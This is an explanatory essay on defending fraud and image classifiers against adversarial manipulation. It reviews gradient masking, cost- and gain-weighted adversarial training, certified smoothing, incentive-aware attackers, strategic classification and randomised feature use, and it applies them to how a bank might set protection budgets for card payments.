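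Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which weak or misleading gradients hinder the attack even though the model isn't hard to fool. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a developer who only ran the same attack for longer would have been falsely confident in the model's robustness.

GAIRAT's developers acknowledged that their method doesn't perform equally well against all attacks, and argued that training on one attack shouldn't be expected to defend against every other. That would be a fair answer for an attack with a larger budget, but the scaled attack stayed within the original one. Because the training objective covers every change within that budget, however the attacker finds it, the scaled attack's success means that ordinary PGD had stopped finding the worst changes.

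Several later studies found the same pattern. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested GAIRAT against each of the four attacks in AutoAttack separately, and its robustness fell sharply under three. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), almost all the methods that emphasise important examples beat plain adversarial training against PGD but did worse against the strongest attack.

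Unreliable step counts, which Wang, Liu and colleagues blamed for GAIRAT's weakness, can't fully explain it. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found that MAIL, which doesn't use step counts, also did much worse under stronger attacks. That paper's own weighting scheme beat GAIRAT by 9.6 percentage points under AutoAttack, so difficulty weights don't all fail equally. But a gain measured only with PGD is weak evidence that any of them works.

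### A five-dollar payment that takes the weight

Even if difficulty weighting held up against every attack, it could still give more weight to less harmful errors. In an invented example, two fraudulent payments are worth $5 and $2,000. PGD makes the model misclassify the small payment after one step and the large one after eight of its ten steps. GAIRAT's formula with λ = 0 then gives the small payment about 400 times as much weight as the large one.

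Suppose the model can't protect both payments and the developer is choosing between two sets of parameters. With set A, the losses under attack are 0.2 on the small payment and 1.2 on the large one. With set B, they are 0.9 and 0.3. In a model with two classes, an attack succeeds when the loss is above about 0.69 (in natural logarithms), so A protects the small payment and B protects the large one.

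| Weights | Average loss with A | Average loss with B | Training prefers | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.60 | B | $5 |
| By difficulty | 0.20 | 0.90 | A | $2,000 |
| By gain | 1.20 | 0.30 | B | $5 |

Equal weights happen to give the right answer here, and the difficulty weights turn a loss of $5 into one of $2,000.

The mistake may be temporary, because GAIRAT recomputes the weights throughout training. Under A, the large payment may become easier to flip, which would raise its weight. Training might then return to B or settle somewhere in between. But the large payment never gets more weight than a $5 payment that is equally easy to attack. And a small payment that looks too much like an honest one for any model to protect can keep a large weight throughout training with no benefit.

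A bank could multiply the two weights, so that only examples that are both valuable and vulnerable get a large weight. It would still have to test the resulting model against several different attacks, because the difficulty weight could cause the same gradient masking.

### Weights by harm

Zhang and Evans put their table of harms, the cost matrix, into training by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean examples:

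$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_j\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k}C_{jk}\,e^{-J_{ik}}\Big)$$

Here C is the matrix entry for turning label j into label k, and the second part covers only the pairs where C is positive. N is the number of examples, N with the subscript j is the number with label j, and α balances robustness against clean accuracy. J is a lower limit on the true label's score minus label k's score after any change within the budget. If J is positive, no attack within the budget can make the model label that example k. Computing J doesn't require an attack, so this guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented.

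The penalty grows less than proportionally with the cost, especially when the guaranteed lead is small or negative. With a single harmful label and a guaranteed lead of 2, raising the cost from 1 to 10 raises the penalty from 0.13 to 0.86, nearly sevenfold. With a lead of −1, the same change raises it from 1.31 to 3.34, about two and a half times. Multiplying the cost by 10 is the same as requiring an extra lead of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The cost therefore works much like a weight on examples where the model already resists attack, but it hardly changes the strength of the training signal on examples that are far from protected.

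In one experiment with handwritten digits, the only harmful mistakes were those that turned another digit into a 1. A model trained to resist all changes equally left 198 of 8,865 test digits without a guarantee against such a mistake. Training with the cost matrix cut that number to 12 and lowered clean error from 3.39% to 3.29%. Across all the tasks with equal costs, the share of unprotected digits fell by roughly 30–90%, and usually by more when the matrix had fewer harmful entries. That makes sense, because a model that can ignore most mistakes has more freedom to prevent the rest.

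Another experiment was loosely based on cheque forgery. Changing a digit to a larger one had a cost equal to the square of the difference, so changing 1 to 9 had a cost of 64 and changing 1 to 2 had a cost of 1. The average guaranteed cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. But the networks were small, and the method for computing J doesn't work on large ones.

### Certifying larger networks with random noise

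*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought cost matrices to larger networks. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. A small change to the original image can only slightly shift the proportions of the labels, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

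The size of the change that the classifier can certainly withstand is its certified radius:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big]$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that get the winning label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The program estimates the shares from a sample and allows for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

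Xin and colleagues calculated the radius using the most common harmful label instead of the runner-up. Suppose that 70% of the noisy copies of a cat get the label "cat", 25% get "dog" and 1% get "truck". With σ = 0.5, the ordinary radius is 0.30. If only "truck" is harmful, the relevant radius is 0.71. The network is the same, but the second radius is larger because it ignores the harmless confusion with "dog".

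They counted an image as protected if its radius was above 0.5. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that size could shift every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or a few values by much more.

They compared ordinary smoothing methods, the same methods with extra weight on sensitive examples, and a new margin-based method. The new method adds a penalty for each example whose certified radius is below a chosen threshold, which is different for sensitive examples than for others. Once an example's radius passes its threshold, the penalty disappears and training can focus on the remaining examples.

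| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Sensitive examples protected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain noise training | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with weights | 64.2% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, best weighted method | 66.1% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10, margin method | 67.5% | 54.8% |
| Imagenette, plain noise training | 80.3% | 64.6% |
| Imagenette, the same with weights | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| Imagenette, margin method | 79.6% | 81.1% |
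| Skin lesions, best unweighted method | 82.7% | 21.1% |
| Skin lesions, best weighted method | 81.8% | 21.7% |
| Skin lesions, margin method | 83.2% | 34.4% |

On CIFAR-10, with one sensitive class, simple weights achieved most of the improvement. They more than doubled the protection that plain noise training gave and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The margin method was just 1.3 points better than the best weighted method. The improvement was large partly because Xin and colleagues reported results for classes that an ordinary model often gets wrong, which have more to gain than classes that are already well protected.

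On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the same weights lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The margin method protected more images and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

The skin-lesion data come closest to a real use. Xin and colleagues weighted mistaking a malignant lesion for a benign one ten times as heavily as the reverse. The weights raised protection from 11.8% to 19.7% for plain noise training and from 11.4% to 21.7% for the best weighted method. But another method reached 21.1% without any weights, so weighting looks like a way to catch up with a better training method. The margin method was clearly ahead, though it recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions even without an attack. Its overall accuracy was still 83.2% because most of the lesions are benign.

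### Moving from classes to single payments

All of these harm weights are assigned to classes. A cost matrix has the same entry for fraudulent payments of $15 and $2,000, because both are fraud that the model mistook for an honest payment. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) motivates class weights with a model that recognises banknotes, where an attacker would rather fake a 100-dollar bill than a 1-dollar one. Class weights can reflect that preference because each denomination is its own class, but fraudulent payments of all sizes share one class, so the matrix leaves out most of the variation in value that matters to the bank.

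The formulas allow a bank to split fraud into several classes by amount, or to replace the matrix entry with a separate weight for each payment. For a fraudulent payment, the obvious weight is the amount the bank would lose.

Honest payments can go into training unattacked, but they need a loss weight above zero, since the model could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging every payment. Their weight should reflect what a false alarm costs the bank, such as the price of a phone call to the customer and the risk of losing the sale.

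Gains can also be so uneven that a few payments dominate training. In the earlier example of 900 payments of $50 and 100 of $2,000, weighting by gain gives the large payments 82% of the total weight. The effective size of a weighted sample, a standard measure of how much information it holds, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 149, compared with 1,000 actual payments, so the model could learn the peculiarities of the 100 large payments. Weighting by the square root of the gain raises the effective size to about 479, but gives the large payments less weight than their gains warrant.

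### When weights lose their effect

Weights have little effect if the model makes no mistakes in training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this without attacks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had an effect.

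The shape of the loss explains why. Once a network is right about an example, its loss is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the lead of the true label. Multiplying that by a weight w gives:

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to a fixed shift of about 5.5 in the lead. Leads keep growing as long as training continues, and a shift of 5.5 hardly matters once the lead reaches 100. In simple models, the final boundary depends only on where the training examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of the effect.

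Several training choices let the weights keep some influence. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, does this by stopping the leads from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't. Stopping early also works, and developers often do so anyway. A language model usually fine-tuned for three or four passes needed more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights settled down. The loss function matters too. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the evidence that weights lose their influence came entirely from losses with this exponential tail.

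Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show how the weights affect the early part of training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model of this process, the weights change the order in which the network learns but not where it ends up.

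Adversarial training differs from ordinary training because the model usually can't fit all the attacked examples. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested weights on 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses. In ordinary training, a large weight on the horses only slightly reduced accuracy on cats. In adversarial training, raising the weight on horses from equal to that on cats to 150 times as large lifted accuracy on attacked horses from 0% to about 50%, but cut accuracy on attacked cats from 100% to about 50%. No ratio gave good results for both.

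They explain this by how well the model separates the classes. In their simplified model, the best boundary between two overlapping groups moves by

$$\frac{\ln\rho}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{S}$$

when the developer multiplies the weight of one group by ρ. Here d is the number of features and S measures how well separated the groups are. Halving the separation doubles the effect of the same weight. Adversarially trained networks separate classes poorly, so their weights act strongly and do more damage to whatever has less weight.

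For a bank using adversarial training, the greater danger is therefore that gain weights will have too much effect, rather than none. Protecting a few large payments could leave the model nearly useless on the rest, and fraud is so rare that the bank may already need large weights for the model to detect it at all. The bank should try several strengths of weighting and compare the total losses.

The weights could still lose their effect if the budget is small, the network is large and training is long. If the loss on attacked training records is close to zero, changing the weights probably won't make much difference. Removing some of the less valuable records might still work, since Byrd and Lipton found that dropping examples of one class affected the final network even when weighting didn't. Larger budgets for valuable payments should also keep their effect, because they change the attacked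 records themselves, and a model that fits all its training data still depends on where those records lie.

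## When the defender misjudges what the attacker wants

A bank that concentrates protection on large payments assumes, sometimes wrongly, that thieves value a payment by its amount. *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks* (Baisden, 2026) describes thieves who charge $1 or nothing to a stolen card to check whether it still works. If it does, they can sell the card at a premium or use it to buy thousands of dollars' worth of goods. Mastercard has identified more than five million of these tests, which many card issuers dismiss because the amounts are low.

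With a profit margin of $10, gain-based training gives a $1 payment a budget of zero, so the model never trains on an attacked version of it. But a thief may use a $1 payment as a test, and if one successful test in ten leads to a theft of $2,000, each successful test is worth about $200 to the thief.

Kireev and colleagues tested some such mismatches on payments and loans, but the budgets they compared differed in size as well as in distribution. Image research can measure the effect of a mismatch more cleanly, because the attacker's budget can stay the same while the aim changes.

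### Attackers who want particular mistakes

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, object that ordinary adversarial training assumes an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong. Their attacker has a goal of its own, which they write as a matrix u. The entry u(y, k) is what the attacker gains when the model gives label k to an image whose true label is y. This looks like a cost matrix, but it records the attacker's gain instead of the defender's harm. For each image, the attacker chooses the change within the budget that leads to the most valuable label:

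$$\delta_i^{u}\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ u\big(y_i,\ \hat y(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

Here ŷ is the label the model returns. If no label the attacker can reach is worth anything to them, they leave the image unchanged.

The defender rarely knows u exactly, so the method uses a set U of utilities that seem plausible, called an incentive uncertainty set, and trains against the worst of them:

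$$\min_\theta\ \max_{u\in U}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{u}),\,y_i\big)$$

If U contains every possible utility, it includes that of an attacker who is equally happy with any wrong label. This attacker can cause any mistake the others can, so no other attacker can do more damage, and the objective becomes ordinary adversarial training. If U is empty, nobody has a reason to attack, and the model trains on clean images. The defender's knowledge determines where training falls between these extremes.

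Only the order of the attacker's preferences matters when the attack takes place. An attacker who values "truck" at 2 and "dog" at 1 will choose "truck" whenever both are within reach, and so will one who values them at 10 and 1. (This holds because the budget is fixed and attacking is free. A thief who has to pay for each edit also cares how much more one target is worth than another.)

During training, however, the sizes of the attacker's values can matter, because PGD needs a quantity that changes smoothly and a label doesn't. One option is the attacker's expected gain, treating the model's probabilities as chances. Suppose one small change to a photograph of a cat would raise the probability of "dog" by 0.10, and another would raise "truck" by 0.03. If the attacker values "dog" at 1 and "truck" at 2, the changes add 0.10 and 0.06 to the expected gain, so the simulated attacker chooses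 "dog". If "truck" is worth 10 instead, the second change adds 0.30, and the attacker chooses "truck". The model then trains on different images, although the attacker's order of preference is the same.

### The price of a wrong guess

The most useful experiments use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. One attacker tries to make the model label an animal as a vehicle, or the reverse. Another tries to cause a wrong label within the same category, such as a cat labelled as a dog. The table gives accuracy under attack for a model trained against the first attacker, a model trained against the second, and a model given ordinary adversarial training.

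| What the model expects | If the guess is right | Ordinary training, same attacker | If the attacker accepts any error | Ordinary training, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of category | 73.4% | 67.4% | 33.4% | 45.5% |
| Error within the category | 52.5% | 49.6% | 40.7% | 45.5% |

A defender who guesses that the attacker wants to change the category gains 6.0 points if the guess is right and loses 12.1 if the attacker accepts any error. If the defender instead guesses that the attacker wants an error within the category, the corresponding gain is 2.9 points and the loss is 4.8.

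Less is at stake in the second case because most successful attacks stay within the category. The ordinary adversarially trained model gets 79.8% of clean images right. An attacker who accepts any error lowers that by 34.3 points, one who must stay within the category by 30.2, and one who must change the category by only 12.4. Cats look like dogs, so resisting the within-category attacker requires nearly everything needed to resist all attackers. A model trained against the attacker who must change the category can leave the difficult boundary between cats and dogs undefended, which makes its task much easier but leaves that boundary open to other attackers.

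The focused model isn't much harder to attack, even when the defender guesses the attacker's goal correctly. Its clean accuracy is 85.1%, and the expected attacker lowers that by 11.7 points, compared with 12.4 points for ordinary training. The focused model's 6-point advantage is real, but nearly all of it comes from higher clean accuracy rather than fewer successful attacks.

If every image is attacked, the defender must be about 67% sure that the attacker wants a change of category for the focused model to have the higher expected accuracy. For errors within the category, the figure is about 62%. But if attackers alter only 10% of images, the focused model gets 79.9% of all images right even when the guess is always wrong, compared with 76.4% for ordinary adversarial training. An unhardened model that got 95% of clean images right and no attacked ones would score 85.5%, so at that rate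 of attack, anyone who counts all errors equally would do better not to harden the model. The reason for hardening is that the errors attackers cause do more harm, which also makes a wrong guess about the attacker matter more.

These results apply only partly to fraud, because this matrix, like a cost matrix, can't represent one fraudulent payment being worth more than another. The experiments show how much a model can lose by relying on a belief about the attacker, but a bank can't use the 12-point figure as an estimate for its own detector.

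### Hedging between attackers

A defender who has a best guess about the attacker but doesn't fully trust it can train against the assumed attacker most of the time and against other attackers the rest of the time. *Adversaries With Incentives* tests this hedge with different shares of training for the other attackers. Hedging gives some protection when the guess is wrong but loses some of the advantage when it is right. Even when the other attackers took up all of the training, the model did worse in the worst case than one given ordinary adversarial training.

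A likely reason is that an attacker with a particular goal often has to aim for a label that is hard to reach. An attacker in training who tries to get a cat classified as a truck may fail, while one who accepts any wrong label would have got it classified as a dog. Training against a mix of specialised attackers is therefore weaker than training against one who can choose the easiest mistake for each image.

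*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a defender placing resources whose locations an adversary may observe. Hedging reliably helped only when the defender's beliefs about the adversary were misleading, and it helped more as the adversary observed more. This suggests that a bank with years of good fraud records has less reason to hedge than one entering a new market.

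The defender can also be wrong about how carefully the attacker chooses. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models an attacker who usually picks good targets but sometimes picks worse ones:

$$P(j)\propto e^{\lambda U_j}$$

Here U is the value of target j to the attacker, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 2, a target worth 1 attracts about 88% of attacks and a target worth 0 attracts the other 12%. In the paper, a defence tuned to this attacker was tested against 18 others, including some who chose by quite different rules. It beat a defence designed for a perfect attacker in 12 cases, lost narrowly in four and roughly tied in two. This is an argument against a bank removing all protection from payments just below the point where attacks become profitable. Some thieves will attack an $8 payment even if the bank estimates that it isn't worth their time.

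### Small errors about costs

A defender can also be right about what attackers want but wrong about their cost function, meaning how hard each change is for them to make. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) studied classifiers that score people by a weighted sum, when those people edit their own records to get accepted. For any two different cost functions, they constructed data on which some classifier is perfect under each, but a classifier that is perfect under one gets half the cases wrong under the other.

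They designed those data to be as bad as possible, so they also examined a more ordinary case in which good and bad applicants form two overlapping bell curves. If a lender knows exactly how far applicants can push their scores, it can raise the bar by that amount and lose nothing. If the estimate is off, the error rate rises by:

$$\Phi(s)-\tfrac12\big[\Phi(s-e)+\Phi(s+e)\big]$$

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, s is half the distance between the two groups' centres, and e is the lender's error in predicting how far scores will move. Both s and e are measured in standard deviations. With s = 3, an error of 1 adds one percentage point, but an error of 3 adds 25.

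Mistakes about the cost of cheap edits are the most dangerous. Suppose applicants have $10 to spend. If the lender thinks an edit costs 20 cents when it actually costs 10, applicants can make 100 edits instead of the 50 the lender expects. The same ten-cent mistake about a $20 edit makes almost no difference.

The formula gives the same result whether the lender sets the bar too high or too low, so a deliberately cautious guess can also fail. If edits cost more than the lender assumed, good applicants whom the model wrongly rejects can't afford to clear the higher bar. So a lower bound on costs is enough to keep attackers out, but not to protect accuracy on honest people. The problem should be smaller for card payments, since honest customers rarely edit a payment to avoid being flagged as fraud.

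Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is similar to the uncertainty set for incentives. The lender sets a lower and an upper limit on each price and trains against the combination of prices within those limits that does the most damage. The resulting guarantee holds for any prices within the limits, but the set should be no larger than necessary, because training converges more slowly with a larger set.

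The defence itself may push prices outside those limits. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants' families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In the paper's simulations, a classifier that anticipated such effects did somewhat worse in the first of two periods but had a lower total loss. Part of the improvement came from changing later applicants' costs in ways that made gaming harder. Similarly, a bank that makes its detector ignore card type could change what cards sell for, so its old price list may be wrong for the thieves who face the new model.

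### The case for staying uniform

The best argument for equal protection is that defenders often don't know what attackers want. Card testing shows that even a bank, which sees the amount of every payment, may misjudge what a payment is worth to an attacker. Bier makes the same point about terrorism. Nobody would spend an entire security budget on defending against smallpox, however terrible an attack would be, because the attackers may not have the virus or may fear an epidemic at home.

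Attackers also adapt. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses from enumeration, in which criminals guess card details by trying many combinations, fell 16% in the second half of 2025 from a year earlier. Criminals moved towards deceiving customers, and Visa identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams over the same six months. EBA (2025) describes a similar shift in Europe, where strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but criminals increasingly manipulate payers.

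But this evidence doesn't favour uniform training. If a thief persuades a customer to send the money, there may be no edited record for a model to catch, whichever kind of adversarial training it had. When thieves move from large payments to small ones, the defence may be working as intended. The move is a problem only if the small payments were worth more than the bank thought, or if the thieves can make enough of them to steal a large total.

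Attackers' gains also change over time, but a model's budgets are fixed when it is trained. Visa reports that average ransom payments fell by 66% between the second and third quarters of 2025. A defender who had based its budgets on the earlier average would have assumed nearly three times the actual gain. That error is wasteful but safe. It would be far more worrying if the gain tripled after training, because attackers could then profit from edits that the model was not trained to resist.

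The usual reply is that uniform training also assumes something about the attacker's aims, namely that a thief would spend as much to steal $15 as to steal $2,000.

The strength of this reply depends on how the attackers differ. If they want different wrong labels, ordinary adversarial training is the cautious choice. It covers all of them, because an attacker who accepts any error can do whatever the others can. If they differ in how much they will spend, a uniform budget covers only those who stay within it. To cover them all, the bank would have to give every payment the largest budget that any attacker might use on any payment.

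On the card data, that budget is only $20.30, the price of making every edit on the list. A bank that knows nothing about what thieves want could reasonably choose it and accept the loss of accuracy. For home loans, the same caution would require budgets of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a model trained that way might ignore most of what applicants can change. Not knowing what attackers want is therefore a good reason to choose a large uniform budget where the loss of accuracy is acceptable, but not a good reason to choose a small one.

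### Choosing a minimum level of protection

Most defenders know something about what attackers want but not enough to leave the cheapest targets open. They can keep gain-based budgets and add a minimum b:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\max\big(g(x)-\tau,\ b\big)$$

Bier's model often recommends leaving low-value sites undefended, which appears to count against giving every payment a minimum level of protection, but its reasons don't apply well to payments. One reason is that an attacker who strikes once is very unlikely to hit any particular site among thousands of similar ones. The other is that guarding each site costs money. A fraudster with a script can attack thousands of payments, and the bank doesn't pay separately to protect each one. The protection lowers accuracy instead, but the loss may be small if the minimum is small.

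To choose b, the bank should start by listing the attackers it can't rule out, with a gain for each. One might gain the amount of the payment, and another might want to know whether the card works. A third might spread the cost of a bought card over many payments, making it worth using even for a $15 one. *Adversaries With Incentives* considers inferring attackers' aims from their past attacks, and a bank could do this with its fraud records. It should include blocked attempts, because successful frauds partly reflect what the old detector missed.

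The bank should also judge small payments as a series. European payment rules, for example, let banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only while the customer's payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

The bank next picks a few minimums that pay for different edits. On the card data, zero, 30 cents and $20.30 are enough for a first comparison. The bank then trains a model with each minimum, using an attack that doesn't let 30 cents pay for three device changes, and tests every model against every attacker on the list. If it also weights the loss by gain, it needs to give low-value payments a minimum weight too, or training will barely respond to attacks on them.

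For each pair, the bank adds up fraud losses and the cost of false alarms. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars a month.

| Minimum budget | Loss if thieves want the amount | Loss if thieves test cards | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 300 | 140 |
| $0.30 | 110 | 170 | 170 | 10 |
| $20.30 | 150 | 160 | 160 | 50 |

A model's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any of the models would have had against the same attacker. In *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2023) placed intrusion detectors to minimize worst-case regret when the attacker could have any of several goals. They noted that this rule is often less conservative than minimizing the largest possible loss. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) recommends the same rule when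 the attacker's budget is uncertain but limited.

In the table, minimising the largest loss selects $20.30, while minimising regret selects 30 cents. Regret seems the better guide here, because moving from 30 cents to $20.30 saves $10,000 if thieves test cards but costs $40,000 if they don't. If the bank is willing to estimate the probability of card testing, even a very rough estimate would be enough to choose, since 30 cents has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 7% and 80%.

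The model with the lowest maximum regret isn't always a compromise. In the image experiments, the maximum regret under attack is 6.0 points for ordinary adversarial training and 12.1 for the model trained against attacks that change the category. A defender who had only those two models and cared only about attacked images should choose the ordinary one.

The answer also depends on which attackers the bank lists, and it can list only the aims it has thought of. Visa advises companies to track where fraud is moving as well as how much of it there is. This bank can do that by counting fraud attempts on the payments that get only the minimum budget, including $1 charges it declined, and repeating the comparison if the number starts to rise.

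## Removing or randomising features instead of retraining

Adversarial training keeps the features that attackers can fake and teaches the model to resist the fakes. A defender could instead mask those features, or leave them out of the model, as Kireev and colleagues did in the models they used for comparison. Masking requires the defender to know which features attackers can change, but not how much the changes cost or how much an attacker gains from an attack.

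### When masking is enough

The Twitter bot data cover about 3,400 accounts. The price list covers likes and retweets per tweet, at 2.5 cents each, and the account's own tweets and replies, at $2 each. Masking all four features lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3%. A perfect adversarial training method that lost no accuracy would have scored only 0.2 points higher than masking, so adversarial training was not worth doing on this data.

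A trained defence is therefore worth using only if it is more accurate than the masked model. On payments and loans, masking lowers accuracy enough that training can help.

The bot result may be specific to the dataset. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) got 77% accuracy on the same accounts with a decision tree that uses at most three yes-or-no questions. If three questions are enough, it isn't surprising that removing four features barely lowers a model's accuracy. The best published model for these accounts reached about 86%, and if some of that extra accuracy comes from likes and retweets, masking would lower a better detector's accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

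Masking also depends on a complete price list. The bot list has no price for followers, although Hays and colleagues describe datasets of fake followers that researchers bought from online sellers. A masked model that still uses follower counts would be vulnerable to anyone who buys followers.

A bank could also hide a feature only on payments worth more than the feature costs to fake. If a new card costs $20, the bank would need to hide card type only on payments above $20. Applying this rule to every feature would leave no profitable edit, without adversarial training. The method would fail if the fraudster could change the amount, and on home loans it would hide almost every feature. But on payments it is a tougher baseline for gain-based training than full masking, because it keeps more information. Kireev and colleagues didn't test it.

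### Relying on a feature less

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) argues against dropping some features and trusting the rest, because this treats each feature as either effortless or impossible to fake. Most behaviour can be changed with some effort, so the paper's method gives less weight to features that are easier to fake.

A simplified version of their model shows why this works. Suppose a person earns a dollar for each point of score, a feature has weight β in the score, and changing that feature by Δ costs ½cΔ². The most profitable change, and the rise in score it produces, are:

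$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{c},\qquad \beta\Delta=\frac{\beta^2}{c}$$

Halving the weight cuts the distortion of the score to a quarter, but the model keeps half of the feature's honest contribution.

A field experiment tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya with an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. When participants could see the decision rule, the predictive performance of ordinary models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The participants were ordinary people earning small rewards, though, and the difficulty could be very different for a professional fraudster.

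### Making a fake a gamble

A defender can also use a feature only some of the time, so that a fraudster who pays to fake it may gain nothing. In February 2026, Tan, Zhao and colleagues presented GAMER, a fraud detector based on this idea, in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*. Three of the nine authors work at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company.

They argue that adversarial training protects a model only against changes close to those it was trained on. A fraudster can fake an account's age or a company's registered capital by any amount, so some changes will always fall outside that range.

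That criticism is fair for small uniform budgets but too strong for adversarial training in general. Zeng and colleagues compared defences for a neural network on four financial datasets, and adversarial training did best on three. On the Lending Club loans, it tripled a score for how well the model ranked bad loans under attack, from 0.105 to 0.316. They trained and tested with the same small budget, so the results don't show whether adversarial training works against large changes. Gain-based budgets come closer to addressing large changes, because they limit what the attacker spends rather than the size of the change.

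GAMER treats each feature as a separate game. Let C be the cost of faking feature i, and ΔU the extra amount the fraudster earns from the fake if the detector uses that feature. If the detector uses it with probability p, the fake earns p × ΔU on average. The fraudster breaks even when this equals C, which gives:

$$p_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{C_i}{\Delta U_i}\right)$$

Suppose a new card costs $20 and would add $50 to the fraudster's expected takings. The detector should then use card type 40% of the time, which is the most it can without making the fake profitable. Using it less often would throw away information unnecessarily. Guards in security games rely on the same kind of unpredictability.

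GAMER trains two models. Completer always uses every feature, while Selector uses a random selection drawn with these probabilities, both in training and in use. If their outputs for a payment differ by an unusual amount, GAMER treats it as a suspected fake and uses Selector's output. Otherwise it uses Completer's. In either case, any payment that Completer flags stays flagged.

The calculation assumes that the fraudster can't see which features the detector has drawn. A fraudster who could see them would fake only those features. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) treats whether people see the draw before they respond as a basic distinction between models of randomised classifiers.

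It also assumes a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a random defence gives a persistent attacker a fresh chance with every try. If a faked payment gets through 30% of the time, at least one of five independent tries will get through 83% of the time. A fixed model would classify all five the same way. Closing the account after a failed attempt makes retrying harder, but a defender should include that in the game before trusting the probabilities.

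### The toy case, recomputed

Tan and colleagues illustrate the game with one feature. A successful fraud earns $50, and faking the feature costs $4. The table gives the fraudster's average profit in each case.

| | Fraudster fakes the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores it | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Detector uses it | $14.80 | $10.36 |

An undefended detector always uses the feature, so the fraudster fakes it and makes $14.80. Adversarial training moves the detector's threshold only slightly, so the fraudster still makes $14.41.

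To find the best probability p of using the feature, set the profit from faking equal to the profit from not faking, using the unrounded payoffs:

$$8.5(1-p)+14.795\,p=12.5(1-p)+10.355\,p$$

This gives p = 4/8.44, or about 0.474, and a profit of about $11.48. The paper reports 0.4515 and $11.34, which don't follow from its payoffs. At a probability of 0.4515, the fraudster would do better to leave the feature alone, making $11.53 instead of the $11.34 from faking it. The error is small and doesn't change the ranking of the methods.

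The table already includes masking. If the detector never uses the feature, the fraudster has no reason to fake it and makes $12.50. Masking achieves over two-thirds of the improvement that randomising does, and it requires no game theory. Randomising saves another $1.02.

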